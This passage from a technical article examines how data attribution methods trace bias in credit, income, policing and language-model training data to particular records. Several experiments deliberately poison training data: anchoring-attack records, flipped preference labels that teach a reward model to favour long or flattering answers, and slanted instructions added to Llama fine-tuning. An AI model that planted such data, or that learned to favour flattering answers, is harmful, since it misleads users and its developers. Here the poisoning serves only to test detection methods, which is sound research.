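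When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was deleted, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Another test used Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and deleted 1% of the data for its *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model. MAGIC's correlation was 0.97 in that test, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

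Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On CIFAR-10, they found an average correlation of 0.91 for 1% deletions and 0.78 for 5% deletions. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, the average correlation was above 0.99 for both deletion sizes.

### What MAGIC would mean for a fairness gap

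MAGIC normally needs a separate backward pass for each test prediction, which takes a lot of compute if there are thousands. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of passes, but with 50 passes for 500 test images, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual effects of removing 1% of the training data.

A fairness gap avoids this problem because it is a single measurement. Chen and colleagues point out that one pass can measure any weighted sum of the model's outputs. For 20 men and 20 women, the smooth version of statistical parity is such a sum, with a weight of 1/20 on each man's predicted probability and −1/20 on each woman's. A developer could therefore estimate every pattern's effect on this gap with the computation needed for three to five retrainings, far less than retraining for thousands of patterns would require. However, the published tests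 measured prediction losses, not gaps between groups.

MAGIC doesn't solve the problem with large groups, however. It calculates the slope exactly but still extrapolates in a straight line, so it would understate the joint responsibility of the bank's two branches as badly as summed influence does. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, the correlation fell as the deleted share rose from 1% to 20%. Those deletions were random, and coherent groups are a harder test. I would retrain to check the score of any pattern that covers 5% of the data, even if the score came from MAGIC.

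The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a record's weight changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense. One workaround is to train the network for a few hundred steps first and use the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit whatever the records contributed during those steps. MAGIC also holds the starting parameters and the order of the records fixed, so its scores apply to one particular training run.

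### How much the optimizer and learning rate matter

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the largest avoidable error in unrolling came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to give each parameter its own step size.

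The researchers derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the actual effect of leaving one record out of one training step. The table shows some of the rank correlations:

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
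| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting for the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. After Deng and colleagues made this correction, most of the remaining error came from treating each step's response as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. Their formula predicts the size of each record's error without retraining, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

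These correlations are mostly lower than MAGIC's, but the two sets of tests aren't directly comparable. Deng and colleagues approximate the Hessian and delete single records, while MAGIC uses exact derivatives, includes the optimizer's running averages, and needs smooth training. For the small image network, the corrected estimates were fairly accurate at one learning rate and almost worthless at another.

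### Do influence functions find the right text?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models by creating a known cause and checking whether the method could find it. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one version on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They picked test cases that only the first version got right and counted how many of the ten sentences the method ranked most influential for each case contained the construction or fact.

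The best results for the largest models varied widely:

| Target | Share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore", which need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | up to 35% |

A standard keyword search, which doesn't use the model, scored 100% on sentences like "the boy hurt himself". It matched the best influence method on the questions and did worse on the rest.

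A method can score low without having failed, because a model can also learn from indirect evidence. For example, the sentence "The boy hurt his knee" may help it learn when to use "himself". For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two parts, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points.

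I suspect social bias is more like the facts than like "there are few cars". A model could learn to associate nurses with women from a huge number of sentences, many of which never mention both. In that case, no small set of documents would be responsible for much of the bias, and an auditor would learn very little from a list of the ten most influential sentences.

The choice of target also matters. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one. For two of the four constructions, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not good enough. A gap between groups is also a difference, so the effects of records that influence both groups equally cancel out.

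The choice of method can also change the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or word overlap. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well in how they ranked the training data, but agreement between types was low. Two auditors using different types of method could therefore blame different documents for the same output. The comparison doesn't show which auditor would be right, because checking that requires retraining.

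### Tracing gender bias to documents

An early example of tracing bias in language used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers often measure bias in an embedding with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how closely two sets of words are associated with, for example, male and female words. Suppose science words have an average similarity of 0.30 to male words and 0.20 to female words, while arts words have 0.22 and 0.26. The difference is 0.10 for science words and −0.04 for arts words, so the gap between the two sets is 0.14. WEAT divides this gap by the spread of the individual words' differences.

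Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used influence functions to estimate how removing each document from a Wikipedia corpus or a *New York Times* corpus would change the WEAT score. They then removed sets of documents, trained new embeddings on the remaining text, and compared the actual change in WEAT with the estimate. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes the agreement as "remarkable". Removing data and retraining is also the experiment that defines causal responsibility, though here the bias measured is a gap between sets of words rather than between groups of people.

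*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) also traced WEAT bias to training examples, but tested the result by fine-tuning. The paper separated examples that amplify bias from examples that reduce it, then fine-tuned the embeddings to undo the effect of the first group or reinforce that of the second. This weakened the bias and sometimes removed it. Like Sattigeri and colleagues' edited models, the fine-tuned embeddings are better evidence that the bias can be repaired than that the identified examples caused it.

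### Tracing bias in human feedback

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers regardless of quality, the reward model can learn the same preference. Such a preference is a bias in a broader sense than a gap between two groups.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find which preference labels caused a reward model's bias. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and switched some of the labels to favour the longer answer (6.56% of the data) in one experiment and the more flattering answer (4.17%) in another. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B as a reward model on the altered data.

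They estimated how each training comparison affected the loss on a carefully chosen validation set, and treated those that increased it as possible sources of bias. The validation set for length bias had 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short, and the one for flattery had 171 in which the better answer was helpful and objective. To save storage, they compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

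Influence was better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods at finding the switched labels. The researchers also applied it to the original data, with no labels switched, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. Both results are about finding bad labels, and don't measure how much less the reward model would favour long or flattering answers if it were retrained without them.

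For a model trained in several stages, it may help to find the responsible stage before looking for individual records. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would have behaved differently if one stage had been skipped. They use a form of unrolling that accounts for momentum, which carries part of each earlier training step into later ones. Their method identified stages that had introduced misleading correlations in image classifiers and in models that detect toxic text. Skipping a stage changes training much more than deleting a few records, so a straight-line estimate of its effect needs particular caution.

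### How large are the models that researchers have retrained?

The strongest evidence comes from deleting data and training again, which becomes harder as models grow. The table shows what four of these studies deleted and what they measured afterwards:

| Study | Model | Data deleted | Measured after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunet and colleagues | word embeddings | traced documents from the full corpus | WEAT bias |
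| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | random fine-tuning examples | loss on test questions |
| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model | random examples from a fine-tuning set of 2,048 | loss on the next token |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium types | all matching sentences found by filters | grammar and facts |

Only the word-embedding study deleted traced data, retrained from scratch and measured social bias again, and its models were far simpler than a modern language model. The two tests of MAGIC on language models deleted only fine-tuning data, so they provide no evidence about bias from the original training. Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain language models from scratch, but they chose the deleted sentences with filters instead of influence scores. They also describe a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues that comes closer to repeating the word-embedding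 experiment on a language model. In that study, deleting the most influential sentences that the filters had missed reduced a small model's accuracy on grammar more than deleting the same number of random sentences.

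## What have these methods found in credit, income and policing data?

Pradhan and colleagues ran Gopher on German Credit, Adult and the police stops, and measured bias by statistical parity. Gopher ranks patterns by an estimate of the quantity in the last column of this table, but the values shown here come from retraining.

| Dataset and model | Pattern | Support | Bias removed | Bias removed / support |
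|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | women aged 45 or over | 5.00% | 55.2% | 11.0 |
| | men aged 45 or over who had repaid all credits on time | 6.25% | 35.8% | 5.7 |
| | no co-debtor, 1–4 years in job, instalment rate 4%, 2 years at address | 5.13% | 14.8% | 2.9 |
| Adult, small neural network | men with a bachelor's degree in the private sector | 7.89% | 12.0% | 1.5 |
| | divorced or separated women aged 45 or over | 6.27% | 11.0% | 1.8 |
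| | women with some college education who are not wives | 7.39% | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| Police stops, logistic regression | Black people under 25, stopped outdoors, not fitting a description | 16.89% | 25.6% | 1.5 |
| | the same, but aged 25–45 | 12.95% | 13.7% | 1.1 |
| | white people suspected of "casing a victim", no violent crime, not near a crime scene | 7.04% | 8.2% | 1.2 |

Two of the lists are slightly out of order. The first two patterns on Adult should swap places, and so should the last two on the police data.

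### Older borrowers in German Credit

The German Credit classifier favours older borrowers. When Pradhan and colleagues inspected the records behind the top patterns, they found mostly older people labelled as low credit risks. Without these records, the training data link age less strongly with good credit, so the gap between age groups narrows. Even the best deletion left 44.8% of the gap, so their claim that predictions become evenly spread across the age groups is too strong.

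Zhu and colleagues report a gap of 19.6 percentage points for a logistic regression on the same data. If this was the same model, deleting the older women's records reduced the gap by nearly 11 points.

The three reductions add up to 105.8%, which is possible because responsibility scores aren't additive. Pradhan and colleagues don't report the effect of removing all three subsets together.

### The missing pattern in the income data

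Pradhan and colleagues attribute the Adult results to the household-income problem. A married man's recorded income may include his wife's, while a divorced woman's is hers alone. This explanation fits the second and third patterns well. It fits the top pattern, male graduates in the private sector, less well because that pattern has no condition on marriage.

The list omits "married", the pattern that shows this problem most directly, although its ratio of about 2 should have put it first.

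Gopher's top three patterns don't include married people as a group. Its limit on overlap between patterns can't explain this, because at most 17% of the married people can be in the top pattern and few if any are in the other two. An upper limit on support, the share of the training data that a pattern covers, could explain it. The demonstration version of Gopher has such a limit, which Zhu and colleagues set to 15% in their example, but the main paper doesn't mention one.

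The more likely reason is still that the influence functions underestimated the effect of "married". Its support is about 47%, so its estimated effect would have to be less than 38% of the bias for it to score below the third pattern's measured ratio of 0.8. The estimate was probably lower still, because Gopher would have underestimated the effects of the smaller patterns too. If it had underestimated every effect by the same factor, the ranking would have been correct, so the error must have been proportionally larger for the larger subset.

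The paper's experiments with edited records use a different list of Adult patterns, perhaps because the model was different. One pattern on that list covers wives with a bachelor's degree, who make up 7.6% of the data and account for 9.1% of the bias. This pattern passed the parent rule, so Gopher must have estimated a smaller effect for deleting all husbands and wives than for deleting this small subgroup. The estimate for all husbands and wives was probably far too low as well, because they are nearly the same people as the "married" group.

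### Two ways to narrow the policing gap

According to Pradhan and colleagues, the police patterns pick out Black people who were frisked and white people who were not. The model learns from these records to connect race with frisking. However, none of the patterns includes frisking as a condition, so deleting the records that match the first pattern also removes young Black people whom officers stopped but did not frisk.

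The baseline regression tree produced a top pattern quite different from Gopher's. It covers white people who were not thin, were stopped outdoors and did not fit a description. Deleting their records removed slightly more of the bias than deleting those in Gopher's top pattern.

Both results can be right, because the gap is a difference between two rates. It narrows if the model becomes less likely to predict a frisk for Black people or more likely to predict one for white people. But Gopher's pattern suggests investigating why officers frisked young Black people, while the tree's suggests investigating why they let white people go.

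The tree's best patterns were competitive with Gopher's on Adult and the police data, but its other patterns were weaker, and one on the police data removed only 0.15% of the bias. Gopher's advantage is clear only on German Credit, where the average ratio of bias removed to support was 6.5 for its three patterns and 3.9 for the tree's. On Adult, the average was 1.4 for Gopher and 1.2 for the tree.

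### What FairDebugger found with random forests

Surve and Pradhan report five FairDebugger patterns for each dataset and fairness metric, along with the change in the forest's accuracy. These are the top patterns:

| Dataset | Metric | Top pattern | Support | Bias removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | statistical parity | overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.00% | 97.8% | −3.4% |
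| | predictive parity | older, in management or highly qualified work | 10.00% | 25.3% | +1.4% |
| | equalised odds | overdrawn account, large loan | 6.38% | 100% | −2.7% |
| Adult | statistical parity | men with a bachelor's degree | 11.67% | 51.9% | +1.5% |
| | predictive parity | women with a bachelor's degree | 5.04% | 2.3% | +0.2% |
| | equalised odds | married executives and managers | 7.94% | 95.9% | +2.0% |
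| Police stops | all three | women | 6.51% | 100% | −1.8% |

The deletions lowered accuracy only slightly and sometimes raised it. The German Credit figures mostly change in steps of 0.68%, which is the relative drop one more mistake would cause if the forest had classified 146 of 200 test applicants correctly. The largest fall, 3.4%, would then mean five more applicants misclassified.

On Adult, the top pattern for statistical parity is male graduates. Gopher's top pattern is almost the same, but it includes only those who work in the private sector, as most male graduates do. Deleting all the male graduates removed 51.9% of the forest's bias, while deleting only those in the private sector removed 12.0% of the neural network's. The extra records probably explain only a small part of that difference, so a subset's responsibility depends heavily on the model. A bank therefore can't assume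 that a score measured on one model applies to another.

The German Credit results for statistical parity are harder to interpret. Each of the top five patterns removed about 90% or more of the bias, with only 5% to 12% of the data. Besides the people with overdrawn accounts, they cover:

- skilled employees with savings of 100 to 500 marks
- people with an instalment plan at a bank and no co-debtor
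- people with no current account and no known property
- women who rent their homes

None of these patterns includes age, although the gap is between older and younger borrowers. Five very different deletions each close nearly the whole gap, so many other deletions might too. Surve and Pradhan could check this by counting how often deleting a random subset of the same size has the same effect.

They offer two kinds of evidence for their patterns. One is the share of good labels in each age group. Among people with overdrawn accounts and many dependants, 70% of the older borrowers and 57% of the younger ones have good labels. This 13-point gap is only slightly larger than the 10-point gap in the whole dataset, where the shares are 74% and 64%. Among the skilled employees with modest savings, the shares are 70.1% and 62%, and the gap of about 8 points is smaller than in the whole dataset.

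The other evidence is how much the forest's reliance on each feature changes after the deletion. On Adult, deleting clerical workers or middle-aged sales workers made sex about a third less important to the forest, which supports the explanation. For two of the German Credit patterns, Surve and Pradhan point to a similar fall in the importance of a feature that combines sex and marital status, but this does little to explain a gap between age groups.

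### Different metrics, different patterns

On German Credit and Adult, no pattern is in the top five for more than one metric. On Adult, the best group to delete is men with a bachelor's degree for statistical parity, and women with a bachelor's degree for predictive parity. A developer who wanted to improve both metrics would get conflicting advice, although the effect on predictive parity is too small to matter. Four of the top five patterns for equalised odds consist of executives and managers, who don't appear in the top five for the other two metrics.

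In the police data, by contrast, statistical parity and equalised odds share four of their top five patterns. Deleting all the women ranks first for every metric, with a reported 100% reduction in bias. Surve and Pradhan note that the forest then stops using sex as a feature. That is expected because everyone left in the training data is male, but it doesn't explain why a gap between racial groups would disappear.

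The three reductions of 100% also can't all be right. The favourable label applies to 38.3% of the privileged group and 30.2% of the protected group. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds by giving the favourable prediction to 80% of the people with a favourable label and 20% of the others, in both groups:

| | Privileged group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a favourable prediction | 43% | 38% |
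| Share of those predictions that are correct | 71% | 63% |

The classifier then violates both statistical parity and predictive parity. Other rates give different numbers, but as long as the groups have different shares of favourable labels, no classifier that gives anyone a favourable prediction can close all three gaps at once. The shares come from the whole dataset, but those in a large test set should be similar. A calculation error therefore seems likely. There could also be an error in the German Credit results for equalised odds, where the reported reduction is exactly 100% for all five patterns.

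### Changing records instead of deleting them

Gopher's other type of result, which Pradhan and colleagues call an *update-based explanation*, changes records instead of deleting them. It shows which features matter, whereas deletion removes all of a record's features and its label together.

Let $\delta$ be the change that Gopher adds to the features of every record in a subset $T$. The labels stay the same. Gopher estimates the new parameters with a single gradient step, in which the changed records replace the originals:

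$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{z \in T}\left[\nabla L(z+\delta, \theta^*) - \nabla L(z, \theta^*)\right]$$

It then looks for the $\delta$ that gives the smallest bias at $\theta_{\text{new}}$, using *projected gradient descent*. Each step moves $\delta$ in the direction that reduces the bias fastest. A step may produce an impossible record, such as a borrower with a negative age, so the algorithm then moves the result back to the nearest permitted values. These are the changes it found:

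| Dataset | Original records | Changed to | Bias removed by deletion | Bias removed by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | women aged 45 or over | men under 45 | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| | men aged 45 or over, all credits repaid | men under 45, existing credits repaid so far | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| | 1–4 years in job, 2 years at address | 4–7 years in job, 3 years at address | 14.8% | 5.4% |
| Adult | divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over | married people | 13.3% | 13.8% |
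| | never-married women | married men | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| | wives with a bachelor's degree | wives with an associate degree | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Police stops | Black people under 25 | Black people aged 25–45 | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| | Black people aged 25–45, outdoors, not fitting a description | white people aged 25–45, indoors, fitting a description | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| | white people suspected of casing a victim, not near a crime scene | white people not suspected of it, near a crime scene | 8.2% | 13.7% |

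The first German Credit change works because most of the older women have good labels. Once the records are changed to describe young men, those labels become evidence that young people repay their loans. This helps confirm that the connection between age and good credit matters. The change would make no sense as a correction to the data, because the women were not young men.

In the last police example, officers suspected white people of watching a potential victim but did not frisk them, which Pradhan and colleagues call a clear case of discrimination. Gopher's change removes the suspicion from the records but leaves the decision not to frisk unchanged. This reduces the bias more than deletion does, but only by making the officers' leniency look justified. A developer who applied it would erase the evidence of the discrimination that the pattern had revealed.

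Zhu and colleagues describe what looks like the same German Credit experiment with the age groups reversed. Their change turns women under 45 into men aged 45 or over, and the gap falls from 19.6 to 11.4 points. This 41.8% reduction is almost identical to the 42.0% in the main paper, so one of the papers probably has its age condition the wrong way round. The main paper's version fits that paper's explanation about older people with good labels.

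### Changing labels to change one person's prediction

Gopher's updates don't change labels, so they can't correct an error like household income in Adult, where the label itself is wrong. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) change only labels in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, and they study one person at a time. If a network predicts a low income for someone, they look for a few training labels that, if changed, would make a retrained network predict a high one. They call the altered training data a *counterfactual dataset*.

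They assume that up to 0.1% of the labels may be biased, and they restrict which ones can change, for example to people in the same protected group as the person in question. To decide which labels to try first, they combine two rankings. The first comes from linear regression, where the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, y_i$$

The weight $z_i$ depends only on the features. If a person's score is 0.47, the cut-off is 0.5 and a record labelled 0 has a weight of 0.04, changing that label to 1 raises the score to 0.51 and reverses the prediction. A neural network doesn't follow this formula exactly, so the second ranking uses the network itself. Training records rank higher if they activate the same internal units as the person's data.

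The method averages the two rankings, changes the top label, and retrains the network. If the prediction stays the same, it changes more labels and retrains again. On small datasets, where only one label may change, it changes the next label in the averaged ranking instead.

Kim and colleagues tested 182 applicants from German Credit. They tried every permitted change to a training label and found that a single change reversed the prediction for 38 applicants. The method found all 38, while choosing labels at random found 17 and choosing the most similar records found 15. On Adult, where up to 0.1% of the labels could change, the method succeeded for 44 of 200 people, compared with 15 for each of the simpler methods.

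The changed records often closely resembled the person. In one case, the only differences were age and weekly working hours. A person shown such a record can question why someone so similar got a different label.

Influence functions were far too slow for this task. On a small dataset about students, the fastest version needed nearly an hour per person. Retraining once took about a third of a second, so trying all the permitted labels (at most 197) would have taken about a minute.

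Many of the individual predictions are fragile. About one in five of the German Credit applicants would have got a different prediction if one other person's label had been different. But this doesn't mean the label was wrong, and changing it might have no effect on the gap between groups. Gopher's patterns are more useful to a developer who wants to reduce that gap, and a counterfactual dataset is more useful to an applicant who wants to challenge a decision.

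### A test with a planted cause

Nobody knows the complete cause of the bias in these datasets, so it is hard to judge whether a pattern found by these methods correctly explains it. Pradhan and colleagues therefore ran one test with a known answer. They added harmful records to the training data using an *anchoring attack*, which places new records close to real ones but gives them the opposite label. Such records can make a model less accurate or less fair without looking unusual.

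A standard outlier detector found none of the planted records. Pradhan and colleagues then grouped the training data into clusters of similar records and ranked the clusters by estimated second-order influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted records.

This is good evidence that influence estimates can detect a problem that a search for unusual records misses. However, the paper doesn't report how many genuine records were in the same two clusters. If the clusters held 10% of the data, an investigator would have a fairly short list to check, but if they held 60%, the ranking would be little better than chance. The test also used clusters instead of patterns, so it doesn't show whether Gopher's own search would have found the planted records.

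## How far can a responsibility score be trusted and acted on?

Retraining without a subset avoids the errors of influence functions and unlearning, but the result is still measured on a limited number of test applicants, and German Credit has few of them. Pradhan and colleagues report supports of 5.00%, 6.25% and 5.13%, which correspond to 40, 50 and 41 records out of 800, so 200 of the 1,000 people are left for testing. Surve and Pradhan's supports are also multiples of 1/800, and in their version of the data 58.9% of people belong to the older group. A test set with the same proportions would have about 118 older and 82 younger people.

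If a classifier approves about 70% of each group, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{118} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{82}} \approx 0.066$$

Surve and Pradhan describe a gap of about 0.10 for their random forest. Its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.03 to 0.23, so the 200 people are too few to establish that the forest favours older borrowers. Zhu and colleagues reported a larger gap, 19.6 points, for a logistic regression. Its interval excludes zero but is wide, running from about 7 to 33 points.

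The removal effect is less noisy than the gap itself because the developer tests both classifiers on the same people, and anyone who gets the same decision from both cancels out. The effect therefore depends only on the decisions that change, and there may be very few of them. Removing the data that match Gopher's top pattern for German Credit cut the bias by 55.2%, or nearly 11 points of a 19.6-point gap. Nine younger applicants moving from refusal to approval would be enough to produce that change. Its standard error would be about 3.5 points, so the responsibility score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, even if we treat the original gap as exact.

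Larger datasets mostly avoid this problem. If the test set were a fifth of Adult's 45,222 records, the standard error of the gap between men and women would be about 0.008.

### Choosing the best of thousands

A search makes the noise worse because it picks the patterns with the highest scores. Some patterns score highly because they matter, and others because the model's decisions about a few people in the test set happened to change in the right direction. The top pattern's score usually reflects both. Gopher's final retraining doesn't correct this, because it measures the pattern's effect on the same test set that the search used to choose it.

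Suppose a search compares 1,000 patterns whose true scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The highest measured score will be about 0.46, but on average that pattern's true score will be only half as large, because true scores and errors contribute equally to the variation. In practice patterns overlap, so their errors are similar and the overestimate is smaller. Comparing more patterns makes it larger.

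This could explain why FairDebugger found five unrelated patterns in German Credit that each removed about 90% or more of the gap. FairDebugger looks for the deletion that leaves the gap closest to zero. If meaningless deletions shifted a gap of 0.10 up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2% of them would leave a gap between −0.01 and 0.01. A search through 1,000 such deletions would find about 20 that appeared to remove at least 90% of the gap.

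The simplest correction is to score the winner on a second set of test people whom the search never uses. Luck in the first set is unrelated to luck in the second, so the second score isn't inflated. But with only 200 test people, splitting them in half would raise the standard error of the gap from 0.066 to 0.093. For a dataset as small as German Credit, it would be better to repeat the whole search over several different splits into training and test data, and score each winner on people whom that search didn't use.

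A *bootstrap* can estimate the inflation without extra data or further training. The developer stores every candidate model's decisions for the 200 people, then draws 200 from them at random with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. The developer recalculates all the scores on this new sample, picks the winner, and compares its score there with its score on the original 200. The average excess over 1,000 samples estimates how much the search inflates the winner's score, and the developer can subtract it. The developer has to pick the winner again in every sample, because resampling only the original winner's score would put a margin of error around a number that is already too high.

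### The same data can produce different gaps

Retraining a neural network from scratch on the same data can also change the gap. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000, using 2018 survey records of 195,665 people. They measured the gap between women and men by average odds, the mean of the differences in true and false positive rates. Across 50 runs, the gap varied widely while overall performance stayed nearly the same.

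The cause was the order of the training records. A network goes through the data many times, and each pass, or *epoch*, uses a new random order. Ganesh and colleagues compared how the gap rose and fell over the epochs in different runs. The average correlation was 0.94 between runs with the same order but different starting parameters, and 0.04 between runs with the same starting parameters but different orders. The results for statistical parity were similar, at 0.96 and 0.03. Longer training didn't help, as the gap was still fluctuating after 3,000 epochs.

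Small groups were the most affected. Among high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups by sex and income, the share whose prediction changed at least once between epochs was almost twice as high as in any other group. This group's results affect the gap but have little effect on overall accuracy.

The most recent batches of records had the strongest effect on the gap. When the researchers trained 1,000 different copies of the network for one more epoch with the records in the same order, the copies ended up with nearly the same gap. A single epoch in which the last batches had equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as much as established bias-mitigation methods. The training data still included every record, so the gap depended partly on their order. A responsibility score therefore attributes the gap to records that might not have produced it in another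 order.

Deleting a subset also changes which records end up in the last batches, even with the same random seed. A single retraining therefore mixes the effect of the missing records with the effect of a new order. The developer can reduce this mixing by keeping the original order and skipping the deleted records, which leaves some batches smaller. Since order accounts for most of the variation, much of that variation should cancel when the developer compares the two gaps. The score would still apply to only one order, so the comparison would be worth repeating with others.

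This doubt doesn't apply to logistic regression with a strictly convex loss, because the loss has a single minimum and training that reaches it gives the same classifier every time. Gopher's results for German Credit and the police stops came from logistic regression, so training noise matters mainly for its neural network on Adult and for FairDebugger's forests. But the division into training and test data is random for all of them. Ganesh and colleagues kept that division fixed, but they cite earlier work that found it notably affected fairness measurements.

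### How many retrainings does a score need?

Averaging over several runs reduces training noise. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gap between runs, $F$ the average original gap, and $k$ the number of runs both with and without the subset. For a responsibility score between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most about

$$\frac{s}{F}\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

The number of runs therefore depends on how large the variation is compared with the gap:

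| $s/F$ | Standard error of $R$ from one run of each kind | Runs of each kind for an error of 0.1 | Runs of each kind for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 8 | 32 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 50 | 200 |

A developer can estimate $s$ by training the original model a few times before testing any subset. The runs with the full data also serve as the comparison for every pattern, so each additional pattern requires only new runs with its subset removed. However, more training runs don't reduce noise in the test set. With 200 test people, even a very precise average over 200 runs would describe only those 200 people.

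Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of one run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07. A developer may therefore be able to train one network with the subset and one without it, instead of 50 of each, and average each network's gap over the late epochs. The researchers tested this only for small networks and didn't delete any data, so the method needs to be checked against separate runs before anyone relies on it for responsibility scores.

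*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) includes the randomness in training in its definition of influence. It treats influence as a statistical test of how easily someone could tell, from a trained model's behaviour, whether the subset was in its training data. In the simplest case, this depends on a ratio $\mu$, which is the difference between the average results with and without the subset divided by the variation between runs.

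For example, removing a subset with $R = 0.5$ reduces a gap of 0.10 by 0.05. If the gap varies by 0.02 between runs, $\mu$ is 2.5, and an observer who saw one model's gap could guess whether the subset had been removed and be right 89% of the time. If the gap varies by 0.05, $\mu$ is 1 and the observer would be right only 69% of the time. The responsibility score is the same in both cases, but a bank that deletes the subset and trains once is much more likely to see an improvement in the first case.

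Even the average and $\mu$ can leave out differences that matter when choosing which record to delete. In an example from Panda and colleagues, deleting one record always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. Someone who trains one model would prefer the first deletion, but someone who trains many and keeps the best would prefer the second.

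Measuring $\mu$ directly would require hundreds of retrainings with and without the subset. The f-INE method instead records, at many points during training, how similar the test example's gradient is to the gradients of batches with and without the subset. Panda and colleagues describe this as a single training run, although the algorithm also trains a second network to remove shared trends.

One test of f-INE used the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with instructions that had a negative slant on Joe Biden added to its fine-tuning data. More than 60% of these instructions were in the top 20% of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages similar gradient comparisons. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less. The tests didn't include a gap between groups of people. f-INE tries every possible threshold for distinguishing the two sets of measurements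 and reports the largest $\mu$. A subset with no effect will therefore tend to get a nonzero score, which is the same problem as choosing the best of thousands of patterns.

### Who is in the pattern?

A responsibility score can be accurate even if the group it applies to is mislabeled. Gopher's top pattern for German Credit is "women aged 45 or over", but the data don't record who is a woman. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release based on a report by Ulrike Grömping, confirms that nobody can recover sex from the variable that combines it with marital status. Widows are also hard to place because the code table doesn't list them under women.

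In this dataset, single men share a code with married, separated and divorced women. The original documentation labelled that code "female", and no other variable records sex. So the 40 records in Gopher's top pattern probably include both older women and older single men. Any single women have a different code, which researchers would have read as male, so the second pattern, "men aged 45 or over" with a good repayment history, may include some women. FairDebugger's "women who rent their homes" probably include single men too.

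Another of FairDebugger's patterns is certainly mislabelled. It supposedly covers highly qualified foreign workers, who would make up 14% of the data. Fabris and colleagues explain that the original documentation reversed the coding for foreign workers. Fewer than 5% of the borrowers were foreign, so the pattern must describe highly qualified Germans.

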